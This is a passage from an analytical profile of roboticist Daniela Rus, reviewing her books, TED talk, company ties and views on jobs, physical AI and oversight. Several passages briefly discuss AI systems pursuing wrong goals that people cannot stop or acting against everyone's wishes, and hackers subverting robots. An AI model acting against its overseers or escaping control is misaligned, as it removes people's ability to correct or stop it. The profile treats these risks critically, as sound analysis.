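Rus published *The Heart and the Chip* with the science writer Gregory Mone in 2024. In its description of the book, the publisher promises that robots will make people more capable rather than "steal our jobs." *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*, Rus and Mone's summary of the book, compares robots to very advanced hammers, whose value depends on how people use them.

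They also imagined that companies might keep making models larger, and that this might work even though nobody could fully explain the results. Or the models could fail after people had come to rely on them, and no one would know how to fix them. Rus called that outcome "my nightmare", and contrasted it with the Hollywood story of machines that become conscious and decide to kill people. She hoped instead for certified AI systems whose abilities people understood well.

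Rus and Mone took the risks of AI more seriously than Rus had in 2018. They wrote that doomsday scenarios "are important and must be accounted for", though they wanted more attention on using AI to solve large problems. They still set aside the strongest version of the fear. An AI system can cause a catastrophe without being conscious if it pursues the wrong goal and people cannot stop it, and a society that depends on systems it cannot understand would struggle to notice the danger in time.

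In April 2024, Rus again argued for small models in a TED talk, *How AI Will Step Off The Screen And Into The Real World* (Rus, 2024). She described what she called "physical intelligence", or physical AI, which is AI built into machines that sense and move. She argued that such machines need AI that fits on board, while current systems depend on buildings full of servers. She also showed software that designs a robot from a written request, and robots that learn kitchen tasks from people wearing sensors. She called for "human guiding hands over AI sooner rather than later", but did not propose a specific law or rule.

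Two of the talk's claims about liquid networks need qualifying. Rus compared a driving system with tens of thousands of neurons to one with "only 19", but she left out the image network that the 19 neurons depend on. She also said that liquid networks "continue to adapt after training". In the 2020 equation, the neuron's state and speed of response change with each new input, but the parameters stay fixed after training, so the network adjusts to new inputs without learning anything permanent. Her example of drones that trained on summer woods and still found their targets in the fall is good evidence for the more modest claim that the networks handle new conditions well.

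### Companies and board seats

Rus did not mention Liquid AI in the talk, although she had co-founded it the year before and it stood to gain if people accepted her argument. The table lists her business interests beside the public positions that coincide with them. She has held each of the board seats at some point but may not hold all of them now.

| Company | Business | Rus's role | Matching public position |
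|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | compact, energy-efficient AI models | co-founder | AI should be small and run on the device |
| Themis AI | measuring how uncertain AI models are | co-founder | AI should be certified and trustworthy |
| Venti Technologies | self-driving vehicles for ports and warehouses | co-founder | robots should do dull and dangerous work |
| The Routing Company | shared transport on demand | co-founder | coordinated vehicles can reduce traffic |
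| Symbotic | warehouse robots | board member | robots help workers more than they replace them |
| SymphonyAI | AI software for businesses | board member | AI helps professionals make better decisions |
| Gartner | technology research and advice | board member | none in particular |

Rus has also sat on the advisory board of the Toyota Research Institute while directing CSAIL's joint research center with Toyota, according to the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's *Daniela Rus*.

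TIME's *Daniela Rus* (2026) reported that Liquid AI has raised more than $250 million and has agreements to supply models for Shopify's search and for some Mercedes-Benz cars. Venti's vehicles have moved over 200,000 containers in the Port of Singapore.

These interests do not show that Rus adopted her views for money. She was already arguing in 2015 that robots should assist people, and her work on small networks came out three years before Liquid AI existed. She helped found the company to put intelligence inside robots instead of in the cloud, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *MIT's AI Robotics Lab Director Is Building People-Centered Robots*. Some of her positions could cost her companies money, since certification would make robots and AI more expensive to sell. But when she told the TED audience that "today's AI has a ceiling", she was also describing the weakness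 of her company's competitors.

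## The Mind's Mirror and Rus's statements since August 2024

In August 2024, four months after her TED talk, Rus published another book with Gregory Mone, *The Mind's Mirror* (Rus and Mone, 2024). It argues that AI can greatly extend what people can do, as long as society deals with the risks. Unlike their earlier book, which was about robots, it is about AI itself, including the chatbots that many readers had begun to use.

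Rus and Mone divide the book into three parts: Powers, on what AI can do for people; Fundamentals, on how it works; and Stewardship, on its dangers and what to do about them.

### Powers

The seven chapters of Powers cover speed, knowledge, insight, creativity, foresight, mastery and empathy. The main claim is that AI strengthens these abilities in people and does not replace them.

The evidence is strongest that AI speeds up work. In a study of some 400 professionals, those who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks in half the time, according to Lessonist's *The Mind's Mirror* (2024), a summary of the book. Weaker writers also produced better work. The book's most striking example is a University of Toronto project that combined AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with other AI systems and found a promising compound against cancer in 30 days. The book's jacket exaggerates this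 kind of result as "discovering new drugs in days instead of years". A promising compound still has to go through years of testing, and most fail.

As an example of insight, *The Mind's Mirror* describes a device by Dina Katabi of MIT that tracks people's breathing and movement from reflected Wi-Fi signals. In early results it detected Parkinson's disease with up to 90% accuracy, which matters because doctors usually diagnose the disease after much of the brain damage has occurred. But 90% accuracy is too low for screening the general public. If 10 people in 1,000 had the disease and the device was right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, it would find nine of the sick and wrongly flag 99 healthy people.

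On learning, *The Mind's Mirror* cites a tutoring program that adjusted its lessons to each child's engagement and narrowed the achievement gap in one elementary school class, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book (2024). One class is a small sample. On creativity, Rus's example in a July 2025 talk was Refik Anadol, an artist who trained a model on 200,000 items from the Museum of Modern Art's collection and used it to make a moving artwork that responded to the weather and to visitors (transcript in Digital Watch's *The State of the model*, 2025). This is a good example of an artist using AI as a medium, but it can't show whether AI makes most people more creative.

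The claim about empathy has the weakest support. *The Mind's Mirror* cites a study in which AI answers to medical questions were rated more empathetic than doctors' answers. At a software company with over 5,000 support agents, customers asked for a manager less often after the company introduced an AI assistant. Both results suggest that AI can produce considerate language, but neither shows whether the people who use it come to understand others better.

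### Fundamentals

The second part sorts AI into four categories by what it does. Rus went through the same categories in NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, an interview that aired in July 2026. A predicting system learns from labeled examples and classifies new ones, such as photographs of cars. A generating system produces new text, pictures or molecules. An optimizing system learns by trial and error, like a simulated car that earns points for getting around a track quickly. A deciding system uses rules to work out possible futures and picks the best, as Deep Blue did when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

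*The Mind's Mirror* explains neural networks with a program that reads letters. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels, so the network has 400 input neurons, one for each pixel. It has 26 output neurons, one for each letter. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly it carries a signal, and each neuron has a bias, which sets how easily it activates. With a single middle layer of 100 neurons, the network would have 42,600 weights.

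The weights start out random, so the first guesses are useless. After each guess, the program compares the output with the right letter, works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. After many rounds, the early layers respond to edges, and later ones to the lines and loops that make up letters. This explanation is sound and gives a beginner enough to see why a network depends so heavily on its training examples.

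The four categories are less useful for understanding current products, which mix them. A chatbot learns to predict the next word, uses that ability to generate text, and then improves through trial and error. Rus told NOVA that most practical systems combine several methods, and she added a fifth category, agentic AI, for software that carries out a whole project instead of giving a single answer.

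This part ends with a playbook for businesses. Its main claim is that the people who run a process should set the goals for any AI used in it, because adopting AI is more than buying software.

### Stewardship

The third part of the book argues that every power AI gives to ordinary users is also available to criminals. Groen's *Navigating the Perils and Promise of AI* lists deepfakes, false narratives, biased data, violations of personal data and hacking among the risks the book covers. In her 2025 talk, Rus gave the example of scammers who got an employee to transfer millions of dollars by using AI-generated video to impersonate the company's chief executive on a live call.

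The chapter on society also discusses AI's effects on young people, who may compare themselves with altered pictures or discover that an online friend is an AI. It covers overreliance too. In *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror* (Rus and Mone), Rus recalls a taxi driver who circled the same blocked streets three times because his navigation app kept recommending them. She thinks people should still be able to write essays, do sums and find their way around a city without help.

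Rus describes overreliance as "not a problem on the scale of ethics or bias". This ranking is surprising because her nightmare in *The Heart and the Chip* was a society that depended on AI it could not understand or repair. The taxi driver only had to look up, but a hospital or power company that had lost the skill to work without AI would be in much more trouble.

*The Mind's Mirror* calls for federal oversight of AI development and a requirement to tell consumers when AI has generated content, according to Publishers Weekly. It also suggests data distillation, which replaces a data set with a new one that has the same general patterns, according to Kirkus Reviews. The book urges business leaders, doctors and regulators to learn more about AI. A disclosure requirement would help with honest companies, but scammers will not label their fake videos. Federal oversight could do more, depending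 on whether the overseer can stop a release or only ask for information.

The Mind's Mirror seems to say very little about AI escaping human control. None of the six chapters in Stewardship mentions it in the title, and none of the three reviews lists it among the book's concerns. The chapter on jobs brings it up in one sentence, "Some experts believe it may threaten our dominance as a species", and then suggests that much of the public's fear is really about work. That may be true of the public, but it doesn't address the experts' concern.

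### Splitting a job into tasks

The book covers employment in a chapter called "Will AI Steal Your Job?" In an excerpt from the chapter, published by Fast Company Middle East as *How to know if AI will steal your job*, Rus repeats her earlier argument that AI automates tasks rather than jobs. The chapter then adds a method for applying that argument.

A worker lists the tasks in the job, then checks each one against criteria from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A task suits AI if it has plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It suits AI poorly if it requires common sense, manual skill or an explanation of each choice. AI can then automate the task, assist with part of it, or augment the worker by making something new possible. Rus's main example is an interior designer. The tasks in the table come from the excerpt, and the choices come from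 applying the criteria to them.

| Task | What matters | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking orders and stock | good records and a clear right answer | automate |
| Measuring a room | accurate sensors, but someone has to bring them | assist |
| Finding furniture | huge catalogs, but the client's taste decides | assist |
| Drawing designs in 3D | fast enough to show a client many more options | augment |
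| Agreeing on a concept | clients rarely know exactly what they want | leave to the designer |

The last step is to check the cost. Rus uses an example from her CSAIL colleague Neil Thompson, in which a bakery with six bakers considers an AI camera system to inspect its bread. The system would save $14,000 a year but could cost $1.7 million to install and nearly $250,000 a year to maintain, so the bakery should keep inspecting the bread by eye.

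This is useful advice for someone planning a career or running a small business, but it doesn't address how many jobs will remain. Suppose AI takes over half the work of a firm's ten designers. The firm can serve twice as many clients with the same staff, or the same number of clients with five designers. The outcome depends mostly on how much more design work customers will buy at a lower price. Rus asks whether the gains will go to workers as higher wages or to companies as profits, but she leaves the question open.

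As evidence that new jobs will appear, Rus cites a study led by the MIT economist David Autor, which found that 60% of today's workers have jobs that did not exist in 1940. The study supports her view that people underestimate new kinds of work. But it covers eighty years, so it doesn't show that new jobs will appear soon enough to help a worker who loses a job at 50.

### What reviewers thought

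The reviews were favorable. Kirkus Reviews called the book an "equitable work" with something for both enthusiasts and skeptics, and praised its clarity for readers without technical training. Publishers Weekly approvingly called it a "rosy assessment" and welcomed it as a corrective to "AI doomsaying".

Groen, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general who once headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, by contrast found many of the listed dangers "very speculative", or likely to be manageable as the industry matures. He liked the business playbook best and gave the book 3.5 out of 4.

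The Stewardship section of *The Mind's Mirror*, which includes remedies, makes up about a third of the chapters, so even a reader who finds the book too rosy can't fairly say it ignores risk. A better criticism is that the book gives a lot of attention to people misusing AI or relying on it too much, and hardly any to AI systems that act against everyone's wishes.

### The book against events

The 2026 employment studies fit the book's main prediction about jobs fairly well, but they suggest that it underestimated the risk to young workers. Brynjolfsson, whose criteria Rus uses, co-wrote the best-known of them, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent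 hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, though total headcount had not discernibly dropped.

Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, may explain much of the decline.

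None of the three found AI eliminating jobs on a large scale, which is consistent with Rus's prediction. But if the American and French results reflect AI, the harm is falling on people at the start of their careers. Rus advises them to learn the tools of their trade and add skills. One likely problem is that beginners often do the routine tasks that her method would hand to AI first. Learning to use AI is still sensible, but it won't help beginners much if employers stop offering the jobs where they learn their other skills.

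Two of the book's statements about AI's limits now look wrong. The first is that AI-generated designs "will be the average of the world's knowledge", with nothing new in them. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said the proof contains a completely new construction. Designing a living room is a different task from proving a theorem, and taste may be harder to learn. But the general claim that AI can only average what it has seen is wrong, and the book's own example of a new cancer compound already counted against it.

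The second is about cost. Rus wrote that automation would take decades if AI got cheaper slowly, which she called "more likely". Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the bakery's maintenance bill would drop below the $14,000 saving in a little over a year, but it probably won't fall that fast, since much of it is for engineers and equipment. For office work that a general model can do without a custom system, though, Thompson's cost barrier is already much lower than the book suggests.

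### Physical AI and humanoid robots

Since the book came out, Rus has focused much of her public commentary on physical AI. In *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* (2025), she wrote that AI had become surprisingly humanlike at producing text, audio and video but remained largely confined to the digital world.

She gave her fullest account of the problem on the Automated podcast, in *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026). Robots can learn some tasks by watching videos, but a video does not record force. She told NOVA that pulling a suitcase uphill takes a different effort from pulling it across a smooth floor. A robot that has only seen pictures can't tell how much effort each takes. Her group therefore puts sensors on people as they do kitchen or construction tasks, and records their muscle activity, posture, gaze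 and what they touch.

Rus is enthusiastic about humanoid robots as a research subject but thinks they are "not ready for prime time". At one demonstration she asked a humanoid to water a plant, and it did so slowly but well. She then asked it to water her friend, and it got ready to pour water on his shoes. She was also cautious about the robots that ran a half marathon in China faster than people, because the course was smooth and free of obstacles, so they could repeat one simple movement.

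This is consistent with the book, in which Rus wrote that plumbers, electricians and carpenters "need not worry about automation in the slightest". That has been true so far. But the purpose of recording construction workers is to teach robots their skills, so it is hard to see how Rus can be so sure that it will stay true for someone who is now 20.

### Efficiency as a measure of progress

Rus now treats efficiency as a goal in its own right. In Capgemini's *When AI meets robotics*, an undated interview, she argued that sustainability must become "a core metric" of AI design alongside performance and accuracy. In July 2025 she cited a projection that AI would use 12% of US electricity by 2030. A year later she told NOVA that liquid networks use 100 to 1,000 times less energy than traditional models.

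On the podcast, Rus predicted a "hybrid future" in which phones, cars and robots run their own small models while harder problems go to large models in data centers. She compared the change to the arrival of the personal computer, which brought computing to people who could never have afforded a mainframe. This time she was open about her interest in Liquid AI, telling NOVA's audience about the company and its agreement with Mercedes. She replied "Absolutely" when the host asked whether innovators should start building on liquid models.

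The energy argument is good whatever happens to large models. Her claim that making models bigger has begun to bring "diminishing returns" is weaker. Epoch AI's index of many AI tests reached a record in November 2026 that was above its earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Better training methods may explain some of that, so Rus could still be right about size alone. But the record gives anyone choosing between a small model and a large one a reason not to assume that large models have stopped improving.

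### Tools, teammates and control

When Rus received a Bavarian technology prize in July 2026, she said that people and machines "form a system" that solves problems neither could solve alone. The relationship was "not a battle between humans and machines", according to Gordon and Shipps (2026) in *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*. *The Mind's Mirror* makes the same point about partnership.

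She is less consistent about whether robots and AI are tools. She told Capgemini that robots are increasingly "teammates, rather than tools". In the NOVA interview she said that robots and AI are tools, neither good nor bad in themselves, and that "they are what we choose to do with them". The difference matters for safety. If AI is a tool, the danger comes from its user, and Rus's usual warning about "supervillains" covers most of what can go wrong. But a teammate makes its own decisions, including some that nobody may have chosen.

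Rus came closest to discussing that danger on two occasions. In July 2025 she listed "loss of human agency" as a long-term risk, alongside climate damage. That goes further than the book's passing sentence, but she did not explain whether she meant people growing dependent on AI or AI taking control from them. She told Capgemini that AI was "not close" to general intelligence and that she was not worried about machines "waking up", though she warned against complacency about systems that already behave in surprising ways. The objection to *The Heart and the Chip*, that AI does not have to be conscious to be dangerous, applies here too.

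Her reason for thinking general intelligence is far off has also weakened. She described even the most powerful models as "highly specialized". Yet on the podcast she recalled an "absolutely stunning" 2023 demonstration in which a single model, GPT-4, showed skill in programming, language and reasoning. She now finds agentic AI "unbelievable". She did not take a position on superintelligence or on limiting how capable AI becomes in any of these interviews.

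Rus told her 2025 audience that stewardship is "not about slowing innovation" but about guiding it wisely. She conceded in the same talk that AI was developing faster than governments could build effective rules. If so, guiding AI may sometimes require slowing it, a conflict she did not address. In a Politico interview quoted by MIT News, she also argued that the US government should treat computing power, data stewardship and the evaluation of models as public infrastructure. Public evaluation would be a check on companies that now mostly test their own products.

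Her most specific proposals are for machines that move. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026), an article published under Rus's name, warns that a hacker could make a car slow down when it should speed up, or make a pharmacy robot put the wrong drugs in correctly labeled containers. More than 30 safety and security standards apply to such systems, but most are meant for predictable machines that do not use AI. The article calls for regulators to harmonize these standards and require resistance to attack. It also calls for limits built into the hardware and mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI.

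An independent override, such as a mechanical brake on a truck, is a clear advance on the book's general call for oversight. It would stop a dangerous machine whether the cause was a hacker, a fault or the AI's own decision. It would not help with AI that has no body, such as a program running in a data center.
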